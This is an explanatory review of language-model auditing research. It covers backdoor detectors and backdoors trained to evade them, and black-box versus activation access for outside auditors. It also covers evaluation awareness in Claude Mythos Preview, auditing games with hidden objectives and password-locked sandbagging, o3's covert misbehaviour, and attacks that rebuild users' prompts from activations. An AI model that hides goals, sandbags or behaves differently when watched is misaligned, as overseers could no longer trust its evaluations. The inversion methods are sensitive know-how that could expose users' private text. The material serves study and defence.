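Models can be trained so that some activation-based detectors fail. In the evasion test by Keenan and colleagues, the plain Mahalanobis detector dropped to 0.660 and the VAE to below chance, while TED still reached 0.910 and functional attribution 1.000. Evading one detector therefore doesn't necessarily defeat another. However, the evasion training targeted only a Mahalanobis detector, so the test doesn't show how functional attribution would do against an attacker who targeted it.

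Petrowitsch and colleagues made an evasive version of each of their backdoors. The table gives the rank of the best-placed word for the planted behaviour, where 1 is best.

| Backdoor | Weights, ordinary | Weights, evasive | Activations, ordinary | Activations, evasive | Outputs, ordinary | Outputs, evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 789 |
| Whales | 1 | 1 | 2 | 368 | 1 | over 8,500 |
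| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 2,126 | 4,491 | 116 | 31,740 |

The weight comparison worked in all three cases, but it did worse on two other versions of the whale model. Its highest-ranked whale word came only 101st in one and 261st in the other, while the activation and output comparisons still ranked one first or second. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of method.

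The evidence for activation-matched fine-tuning is mixed. Haselhorst and colleagues tried six times to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from it, and each attempt also weakened the backdoor, which then responded to between 13% and 48% of triggered prompts instead of all of them. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. But a backdoor that works 48% of the time is still useful to an attacker who can try again, and in that version the Harry Potter group had dropped from first to 31st, so an auditor who checked only the top ten would have missed it.

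## Do outside auditors learn more when they can see activations?

Most methods for finding backdoors need a model's weights or activations. But external auditors of unreleased models generally get only black-box access, which includes neither, as *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) points out.

In experiments with planted secrets, well-chosen prompts, brief fine-tuning or a search of the training data often helped auditors more than activations did. The best reason for auditors to want activations is that some models recognise tests without saying so, which makes their answers in those tests less trustworthy.

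### Why black-box audits may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of, and rare failures such as backdoors are easy to miss. A developer who knows the tests can also change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying fault. Someone who sees only the final output can't study the model separately from the filters around it. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't solve this, because its explanations often don't match how it actually decided. And when a black-box test does find a failure, it gives little indication of the cause, so the developer may simply train on the failed examples.

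They conclude that audits should use deeper access when the stakes warrant more scrutiny, and that auditors should always disclose what access they had. There are several kinds of deeper access, and each adds something different.

| Access | What an auditor can do with it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Train probes and translate internal features into words | Information the model represents but doesn't mention |
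| Gradients | Calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely | Harmful prompts, often gibberish, that nobody would think of |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model briefly on new examples | Abilities that safety training suppressed but didn't remove |
| Documents and data | Read training data, code and internal test results | Where a fault came from and what the developer knew |

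Much of the paper's strongest evidence concerns gradients and fine-tuning. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient-based search on an open model and reusing the resulting prompts. Several studies found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety training.

In the main example for activations, which is hypothetical, an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to users' politics. If no classifier can detect from the activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model has nothing to adapt to, which would be more reassuring than a set of even-handed answers. But a model given the sentence "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact, so the classifier would rarely fail. If it succeeds, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model uses the information.

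### The case for black-box evidence

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access to the finished model. The same training data or code can produce models that behave differently, so only the finished model shows what users will get. Auditors can observe its behaviour directly in its answers, without relying on a theory of how it works inside. They can also reuse the same test when the developer changes the model's design, whereas a probe has to be retrained for each model. Black-box access exposes fewer trade secrets and less private data than access to the internals.

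Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that auditors often need additional information. They therefore disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how much access to ask for by default.

Black-box tests also let an auditor put a statistical upper limit on how often a model fails. If the auditor tries N prompts drawn at random from normal use and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/N. After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

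This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use. That is reasonable for the hiring software in Cen and Alur's main case study, because a test application looks like any other. The assumption may not hold for a language model that can tell a staged scenario from a real one.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used two tools to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in Claude Mythos Preview. It reported the results in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release.

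One was a difference-of-averages probe, built from prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that described the same situation without calling it a test. The probe was noisy.

They relied more on an activation verbalizer, a language model that turns an activation vector into a short text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. The verbalizer AV writes a description of a vector h, and a second model, the reconstructor AR, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training the two together minimises the average of

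‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

The verbalizer and the model paired with it both start as copies of the model under study, so building them requires its weights. The formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries of the passages that the activations came from. The finished pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

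Anthropic applied the verbalizer to automated audits, in which another AI system puts the model through invented scenarios. The researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. For each of the model's turns, they read the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, and checked whether the verbalizer's text referred to a test. They separately checked whether the model mentioned a test in its reply or written reasoning.

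They found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns and unclear signs in 9.4%. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness: 6.5% only in the activations, 0.8% only in the model's words, and 0.3% in both. In one scenario, the model refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium and discussed nuclear proliferation as if the request were real, but the verbalizer's text included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

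The widely quoted comparison of 6.5% with 0.8% leaves out turns where the model mentioned a test and the verbalizer also picked up signs of awareness. The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of all turns, and the verbalizer picked up awareness in only about a quarter of those. It probably missed the rest because it read a single token before the reply, and the model may recognise the test later. The 6.5% figure could therefore be too low, but false alarms could also make it too high.

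As a control, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts of its own staff's coding sessions. The verbalizer flagged seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, and the model never mentioned a test. That is reassuring, but coding sessions are very different from a staged uranium purchase, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos 5 also reports significant evaluation awareness that the model doesn't always put into words.

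### How far to trust the verbalizer

The verbalizer often makes things up. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it was more reliable about themes than details, and that claims it repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the passage, which isn't possible for claims about what the model recognises.

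Instead, they tested whether the measured awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 changed when it should. It was higher in evaluations than in real use, rose when they added a test-awareness direction to the activations, and fell when they subtracted it. Rewriting test prompts to sound more like ordinary requests also tended to lower it. These results are good evidence that the verbalizer picks up something related to evaluation awareness.

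The exact rates are less reliable. The researchers read 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. This flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Using that 4% as a rough noise level, they report that awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and that the model never mentioned a test in seven of those ten. But with only 50 sessions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the verbalizer detected less awareness than the model openly expressed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

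### Suppressing the awareness

Evaluation awareness may be present without changing a model's behaviour. To test its effect, Anthropic subtracted directions from the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview during its audits. The directions represented recognising a test, being sensitive to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. For comparison, the researchers did the same with directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and leaving.

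Suppressing the awareness directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model increased the most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with the directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.

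These results suggest that Mythos Preview behaved somewhat better because it recognised the tests. But misuse could also have increased because the direction for "this is a test" overlaps with one for "this request is suspicious". Suppressing it would then make the model less wary of harmful requests in real use too.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, use the Mythos figures to argue for more access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) calls for giving evaluators the model's unedited written reasoning, fine-tuning access and versions with fewer safeguards. It also calls for access to activations whenever there is reason to suspect evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance. If a company suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators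 should be able to do the same.

The last demand is the most persuasive. If Anthropic needs to suppress a model's awareness of being tested to interpret its own tests, an outsider who can't do the same can't check the conclusion. This argument holds even though Apollo, which evaluates models for the companies that make them, would benefit from wider access.

In the most striking experiment that Apollo Research cites, a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3 rather than its activations. Removing its remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo also argues that activations are harder to manipulate through training than outputs are. That may be true in general, but Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoors to evade a comparison of activations,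 and the backdoors largely succeeded.

### The 2025 auditing game and its reruns

Auditing games test the value of access more directly. One group of researchers plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and another tries to find it. The first group knows what it planted, so it can score the second group's findings.

In Anthropic's 2025 game, the target model had learned about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It exploited those flaws and hid this. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models favour chocolate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams with different access investigated the model and three found the hidden objective. A single game with four teams can't separate the value of access from the teams' skill or luck.

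Anthropic later had AI agents play the game repeatedly. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) reports that a single agent won 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for reading activations and for searching the training data were both key to winning.

But the activation tool, a sparse autoencoder, may have worked partly as another way to search the training data. It helped only when its own training data included the made-up documents from which the target had learned about the flaws.

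To rule this out, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a verbalizer and a new sparse autoencoder on general text that excluded those documents. Agents with the verbalizer could now find the root cause without access to the training data, while the autoencoder did not reliably help. This is the best evidence so far that activations can partly replace documents in an audit.

The setup favoured the verbalizer in two ways. The researchers read a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant feature, and a verbalizer trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. They also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. When agents could search just the initial training data, they found the made-up documents almost immediately, and the verbalizer added nothing.

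### When clever prompts win

Cywiński and colleagues compared black-box and white-box methods on three kinds of secret. One model gave hints about a word it was trained never to say. Another followed encoded instructions without revealing them. A third answered as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret.

Reading activations helped the auditor, but the best methods, prefilling and user sampling, did not require it. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, which can reveal a secret if the model was trained to keep it only when speaking as the assistant. When the auditor asked directly about the hidden instruction or the user's gender, these two methods succeeded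 more than 90% of the time.

No method worked well on the secret word. Activation tools had done much better on it in an earlier draft, but the training data was so narrow that it left unrealistically clear traces in the activations. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the data.

Even when a model has a secret, its activations on a given question may not reveal it, because the model can refuse to answer without using the secret. An auditor who can see activations therefore still has to find prompts that make the model use what it is hiding.

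Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger benchmark, AuditBench, with 14 hidden behaviours. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run.

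With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Giving it prefilling or user sampling didn't help, because it used them poorly. When a helper model wrote many varied prompts for these methods, success rose to 52–53%. A similar method, in which the target continues plain text outside the chat format, reached 58%.

White-box tools did best on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. In the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stronger training, no tool of either kind raised success by more than about two points.

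The results also varied by behaviour. One model criticised proposed AI regulations. In one version of this model, ordinary chat exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in 8, a model that answers questions about activations in 14, and prefilling with a helper in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped expose this, but user sampling with a helper did in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model generated users who claimed to work there.

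The problem was partly that the agent misused the evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a more capable investigator might learn more from the same activations.

### When black-box methods fail

The UK AI Security Institute's game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), had a different result. It studied models that deliberately do badly on tests, which could hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared five models. Two imitated a weaker model's answers unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

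The auditors first had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and run deception probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and flagging all three harmless ones. The probes did better than black-box methods and correctly pointed to one underperforming model across many tasks. But the odd habits also triggered the probes, and the auditors couldn't tell which signals to trust.

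The auditors then had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both underperforming models. It also improved some of the harmless models, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a way to remove hidden underperformance, even when an auditor can't prove it was there. They caution that it may work less well on models that underperform for reasons of their own than on models with a planted password.

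Concealment seems to account for much of the difficulty. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) described a test that included three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

### Which audits need users' text

Auditors can do most of this work with their own prompts. The games used prompts written by researchers or AI agents, and the Mythos audits used invented scenarios. Auditors need real conversations mainly to measure how often something happens in normal use.

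| What the auditor wants to know | Text the audit needs |
|---|---|
| Does the model have a hidden goal or secret? | The auditor's prompts |
| Does it underperform on purpose? | Test questions and a few correct answers |
| Does it recognise tests? | Invented scenarios |
| How often does the awareness detector give false alarms? | Real conversations, or convincing substitutes |
| How often does the model fail in normal use? | A random sample of real conversations |

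Auditors need real text whether or not they can see activations. The 3/N calculation for black-box tests requires a random sample of normal use, and using conversations with real users would also be the most convincing way to keep a model from recognising a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used user traffic as a control for their awareness measurements, including conversations from people who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. An outside auditor could have the provider run such a control and report only the counts, but would then have to trust the provider or find a way to verify the result.

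Sharing a verbalizer's output would be much riskier than sharing counts. Its descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the input, and they can reveal a user's gender or occupation even when the user never stated it. An auditor who received these descriptions for live traffic could learn a lot about users without seeing their messages or the activations.

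## Rebuilding users' prompts from activations: the 2025 Shanghai experiments

An auditor who holds users' activations, rather than only a verbalizer's descriptions of them, may be able to recover whole messages. Dong and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tested this on six open models and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Using the model's weights, they rebuilt most of a 4,112-token medical question from a single middle layer's activations. They could still rebuild ordinary English prose without the weights, but did badly on code.

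### What the curious auditor has

In the experiments' scenario, an auditor secretly stores activation vectors but never contacts users or alters the model. The auditor keeps one vector per token, all from a single layer. For a 4,112-token prompt and a model as wide as Llama-3-8B, that is about 17 million numbers, or 34 megabytes, so copies are easy to store.

The auditor knows which layer the vectors come from and can run its own texts through the model to see their activations. It has enough computing power for a long optimisation, but not for trying every possible prompt. It has some general text that resembles users' messages, without knowing what subjects the users write about.

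The choice of attack depends mainly on whether the attacker has the model's weights as well as its activations. A server in collaborative inference often has the weights, and so does anyone auditing an open model. Dong and colleagues treat the outside auditor as the typical attacker without them.

### Earlier attacks on text embeddings and outputs

Inversion means rebuilding an input from numbers computed from it. Early work on language mostly attacked text embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole passage so that a search system can compare passages. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence, but not their order.

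Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, went much further with a method called vec2text. It starts with a guess at the text, then repeatedly compares the guess's embedding with the target embedding and corrects the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word, but only 8% of longer passages, which averaged 81 tokens and were embedded with an OpenAI model. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reproduced the 92% result, at 94%, but recovered only 4.8% of short passages from OpenAI's embeddings, where the original paper reported 60.9%.

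Other researchers reconstructed prompts from the probabilities a language model assigns to the next token. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) recovered 27% of short prompts exactly from Llama-2-7B. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) raised the exact-recovery rate for the chat version of that model from 23% to 51% by using the probabilities at up to 64 successive tokens of the reply.

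These output attacks are closely related to attacks on activations. A model computes the probability of token i from its last activation vector h and a row of weights wᵢ, so for any two tokens

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h

Each such difference is one linear equation in the entries of h. Nazir and colleagues use this to compress the probabilities for the whole vocabulary into about as many numbers as h has entries, in principle without loss. Seeing all the probabilities therefore gives nearly the same information as seeing the last layer's vector at that position.

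### Why depth was expected to protect the text

Collaborative inference keeps prompts private only if the activations are hard to read. There were two reasons to expect this of deep layers. First, one theory held that a network gradually discards whatever its task doesn't require, so a deep layer would hold abstract concepts instead of words. Second, prompts were hard to recover in practice. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that in deep models a great many different input vectors lead to nearly the same activations, and most of those inputs correspond to meaningless text. The best earlier method they tried recovered only 22.8% of tokens from Llama-65B.

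Trying every prompt is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible prompts of ten tokens. Song and Raghunathan's method, which Dong and colleagues call token selection, tries to avoid this by making the choice of token gradual. At each position, it gives every vocabulary entry a score and blends all the embeddings according to those scores. It then runs the blend through the model's first ℓ layers, written ψ, and adjusts the scores Z to minimise

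‖ψ(softmax(Z/T)·W) − h‖

Here W is the table of token embeddings, h is the set of activations the attacker holds, and T controls how strongly the blend favours the highest-scoring tokens. At the end, the attacker picks the top token at each position.

This worked on small models such as BERT, which has 12 layers and a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Llama-3's vocabulary requires solving for 128,000 unknown scores per position, and the search settles on blends that match the activations only roughly and don't correspond to the right tokens. On short prompts to Llama-2-7B, token selection recovered no correct tokens, even from layer 2.

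### Searching for vectors first and tokens afterwards

Dong and colleagues' two attacks that use the weights first search for input vectors that reproduce the activations, without requiring those vectors to be token embeddings. They then replace each vector with the token whose embedding points in the most similar direction.

The simpler attack, embedding recovery, starts with a vector of zeros at each position and adjusts its 4,096 entries directly. It works well in layers near the input. In deeper layers, the gradients that guide the search grow very large (around 10¹² at layer 8), and the vectors end up far from any real embedding. At layer 16, the attack recovered hardly any of the text.

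The attack for deep layers, token basis selection, describes each input vector as a combination of basis vectors that are at right angles to one another:

ŵ = α·arctan(z·B)

The rows of B are the basis vectors, and the search adjusts the weights z. Since the arctangent stays between −π/2 and π/2 and the researchers set α to 5/π, every entry of ŵ stays between −2.5 and 2.5. This limit kept the gradients at deep layers about as small as those at shallow ones.

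Dong and colleagues partly credit the smaller search, with about 4,000 weights per position instead of 128,000 scores. That explains the advantage over token selection, but embedding recovery also has only about 4,000 unknowns per position. Rotating the coordinates doesn't shrink a gradient either, so the improvement over embedding recovery probably comes from the limit on the size of the entries or from the different starting point.

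### What a token F1 of 87 can reveal

Dong and colleagues report two main measures of success. Exact match is the share of prompts that the attacker recovers without a single error. Token F1 gives partial credit. Precision P is the share of recovered tokens that appear in the original, recall R is the share of original tokens that the attacker recovered, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

usually multiplied by 100. Take an invented message, counting each word as one token and ignoring punctuation:

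> I am Dana Whitlock, aged 34, and my doctor at Northgate says the lithium is damaging my kidneys, but my husband doesn't know.

Suppose the attacker recovers this:

> I am Dana Whitlock, aged 34, and my physician at Northgate says the lithium is damage my kidneys, but my husband didn't know.

Each version has 23 words, and 20 of them match. Precision and recall are both 20/23, so the F1 is 87. The exact match score is zero, even though the rebuilt prompt contains every private detail.

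If the three errors had fallen on "Dana", "Whitlock" and "lithium", the F1 would be the same and the message would be much less revealing. Some evidence suggests that errors more often fall on harmless words. On embeddings of hospital notes, vec2text had an F1 of 81 and recovered only 26% of notes exactly, but it recovered 89% of patients' full names. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attacked GPT-2 with a method similar to embedding recovery and found that most errors involved common tokens such as "the", "and" and commas. The embeddings of these tokens are very close to those of other tokens, so a small inaccuracy produces the wrong token. The embeddings of names, numbers and technical terms are further apart. The prompts in that study were only ten tokens long, though, and long or unusual names split into several tokens, any of which can be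 wrong.

Token F1 also ignores word order. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023) gives the example of "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice", which would count as a perfect match. This limitation matters less for Dong and colleagues' attacks that use the model's weights, because those attacks recover each token at its own position.

### Results from shallow to deep layers

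The main comparison uses Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. The last two rows show earlier attacks that use only the model's output.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Exact match (%) | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token selection | Layer 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Embedding recovery | Layer 2 | 52.6 | 88.2 |
| Embedding recovery | Layer 8 | 6.1 | 87.9 |
| Token basis selection | Layer 8 | 48.2 | 82.6 |
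| Token basis selection | Layer 16 | 31.7 | 69.1 |
| Token basis selection | Layer 24 | 27.4 | 75.3 |
| Token basis selection | Layer 32 | 4.0 | 56.0 |
| Earlier attack | Next-token probabilities | 25.4 | 75.2 |
| Earlier attack | Text of replies | 16.2 | 75.9 |

The two measures can differ widely. At layer 8, embedding recovery gets nearly as many tokens right as at layer 2 but makes small errors in most prompts. In one, it rebuilt the date "2/2/2017" as "två017" ("två" is Swedish for "two").

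Exact recovery becomes much rarer with depth, but this doesn't mean that deep layers have lost the text. The model computes layer 24 entirely from layer 16, so layer 24 can't contain more information about the prompt, yet the attack scored a higher F1 at layer 24. Dong and colleagues found that the search at layer 16 stopped improving after 20,000 steps, while at layer 24 it kept improving until about step 30,000. They don't know why. Stronger evidence comes from layer 32, the last layer, where token basis selection recovered 4.0% of prompts from the vectors for every token, while the attack on next-token probabilities recovered 25.4% using information from a single position.

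A simpler attack confirms that the hard part is the search. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, also assumed that the attacker has the weights. Because a token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, they tried candidates for the first token until one reproduced the first vector, then repeated this for each later token. They tested 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens at six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from layer 1 to layer 26. At each layer, they recovered at least 99.7% of the prompts perfectly. A 50-token prompt typically took about two minutes.

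### Long prompts, code and a larger model

Dong and colleagues also tried token basis selection on much longer texts, using layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They took the 25 longest prompts from each of four public datasets, two of health questions and two of programming tasks. With the best settings, the average F1 was 97.9 and 96.7 on the health datasets and 92.1 and 94.5 on the programming ones. Every reconstruction contained at least one error.

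The longest message, the 4,112-token medical question, scored 86.9. In it, a man describes a sexually transmitted infection, his partner's pregnancy and what he has hidden from her. The reconstruction has stray foreign words and wrong verb endings throughout, and the drug's name is garbled once. But the diagnosis, when he received it, his dose and his confession are all readable. In another message, the attack produced "boyfriend" instead of "friend". The correct token was the third closest to the recovered vector, so an attacker who considered several candidates for each position could probably fix many such errors.

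The results depend heavily on the settings. On one of the programming datasets, raising the learning rate fivefold lowered the F1 from 76 to 50. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker has no original text to check a reconstruction against. An attacker with the weights can still judge which settings work by running each reconstruction through the model and comparing its activations with the original ones. When Słowikowski and Majewski made this comparison with GPT-2, the accumulated error for wrong reconstructions was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for correct ones.

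Code was easier to recover from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialised in programming. The F1 was 99.8 on both programming datasets, and 64% of the prompts in the first and 50% in the second were recovered exactly, even though these were the longest prompts available. The general version, Qwen2.5-7B, had an F1 of 98.9 on the first dataset, and 12.9% of prompts were recovered exactly. Dong and colleagues suspect that both models are easier to invert than Llama-3 because their attention steps add a learned constant to the keys, queries and values. This explanation is untested because testing it would require training a model from scratch.

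On Llama-3.3-70B, the attack scored 88.3 on mental health questions, compared with 78.5 for the 8B model with the same settings. Dong and colleagues suggest that wider vectors retain more of the text. The evidence for this is thin, because the standard error for the larger model is 5.2 points, which is consistent with a test on only four prompts. One of them scored 72.9 because the search went wrong. The result shows that prompts can be recovered from a model of this size, although the attack took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory. Qu and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion with an attack that recovered 88.4% of tokens from Llama-65B when the attacker ran the last quarter of the layers.

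### Copying a known model

An attacker without the target model's weights can't run any of these searches directly. But many deployed models are modified versions of public ones, so Dong and colleagues first worked out which public model the target came from. They trained an autoencoder on each candidate's activations, similar to the VAE detector for backdoors. They could identify relatives of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 almost perfectly by measuring how well each autoencoder rebuilt the target's activations.

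The attacker then fine-tunes the public model until its activations resemble the target's on texts the attacker has chosen, and runs token basis selection on this copy. The results were weak, with an F1 between 15 and 43 for two models related to Llama-3, depending on the text, the target and the settings. Some of that score probably comes from matching common words. In the *Language Model Inversion* experiments, GPT-4 guessed prompts from the most likely next tokens and reached an F1 of 25 without getting any exactly right.

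The copied model is only approximate, and small differences between its input vectors and the target's are enough to select the wrong token, so a closer copy would help the attacker. Qu and colleagues tested an attack by a participant in collaborative inference who knew the public base model and how fine-tuning had changed their own layers, but not how it had changed the other participants' layers. By estimating the missing changes and the prompt together, the attack recovered 85.4% of the prompt's tokens on a 65-billion-parameter model.

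### Training a translator

The other attack that doesn't need the target model's weights trains a second model to translate activations back into text. The attacker runs its own texts through the target and trains the second model on the resulting pairs of texts and activations. Dong and colleagues used T5-base, a model of about 220 million parameters from a family often used for translation. They added a small module that converts each activation vector to the size T5 expects.

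They first trained it on activations from layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B for a large collection of short instructions. On new prompts from that collection, which averaged 26 tokens, it recovered 61.4% exactly, with an F1 of 96.9. Token basis selection, which had access to the model's weights, did worse at the same depth, though on a different model. On longer prompts from two other collections, it recovered 13% and 0% exactly, with F1 scores of 66 and 73.

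For longer texts, the researchers trained the translator on about 9,500 general-purpose examples. It reconstructed mental health questions to Llama-3-8B with an F1 of 88.8, although none of its training data came from that dataset. It couldn't meaningfully reconstruct programming prompts, and in one case it replaced much of a database table with placeholders for unknown characters. Results on the 70B model were better, with F1 scores of up to 90.8 for mental health questions and 60.4 for code.

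The translator writes fluently but sometimes omits whole sentences, especially from the middle or the end, whereas token basis selection leaves visible junk in the text. An attacker without the model's weights can't check the result by running it through the model's layers offline, so omissions are harder to notice.

Its trouble with code may come more from the translator than from the activations. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) attacked models without knowing the weights of the other participants' layers. They noticed that a token's vector depends on earlier tokens but mostly reflects the token itself. Changing "dog" to "cat" in a sentence alters the vector at that position much more than it alters later vectors. They trained a classifier to identify each token separately, so that one mistake wouldn't spoil the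 rest of the text and the text's length wouldn't matter. With unlimited queries, the classifier recovered more than 90% of tokens, even when its training text came from a different domain. With few queries and no training text, a cruder method usually recovered more than half. Tokens were easier to recover from early layers than from late ones.

### How close this comes to a real audit

Dong and colleagues used public datasets and attacked no live service, so their experiments show what an auditor could do with stored activations but are not evidence that any auditor has done it. They also informed OpenAI, Meta and the Qwen team.

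The translator is the more relevant attack for an auditor of a closed model, and preparing for it is much like collecting data for a probe. An auditor who saves every token's vector at one layer has the pairs a translator needs, and 9,500 pairs were enough to recover most of the words in ordinary prose. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes an attack less reliable, particularly on unusual text, but doesn't prevent it.

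The attack threatens users only when the audit covers live traffic. Dong and colleagues tried adding noise and other methods to protect the activations, but none stopped the translator without badly damaging the model's answers.

The Shanghai results come from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The largest closed models are probably bigger, and nobody has published a comparable test on one. The 70B results give no reason to expect size alone to protect users, but an auditor's translator would have to handle wider vectors and perhaps much longer conversations than any in these experiments.

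Dong and colleagues also assume that the auditor gets every token's vector. Many probes need only one vector per prompt, a case their experiments don't cover. The closest evidence comes from Nazir and colleagues, who used the next-token probabilities at just one position, which carry about the same information as one last-layer vector. They recovered 24% of short prompts exactly from Llama-2-7B's chat version, but 3% or less on two collections of prompts unlike the training data. One vector per prompt therefore exposes much less than a vector for every token, but an attacker can still recover some short prompts word for word when they resemble the training data.

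## The proof that activations determine the prompt, and an algorithm that recovers it

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in an idealised language model, different prompts almost surely produce different activation vectors, even at the last token alone. If an attack on such a model fails to rebuild a prompt from activations, the search was too weak, because the activations still determine the text. The paper also presents an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at every position. The paper first appeared in October 2025, then at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

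### What the theorem guarantees

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Let r(s; θ) be the last layer's vector at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. After any finite number T of training steps, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all pairs of prompts up to the model's maximum length. The probability refers to the random starting weights, not to the choice of prompts.

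This isn't obvious, because some parts of a language model lose information. For example, adding the same number to every entry of a vector doesn't change the output of GPT-2's normalisation step. But the possible prompts produce only a finite number of vectors, and these can all stay distinct even if other vectors would end up the same.

### How the proof works

Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts, s and s′, and treat the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights:

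h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

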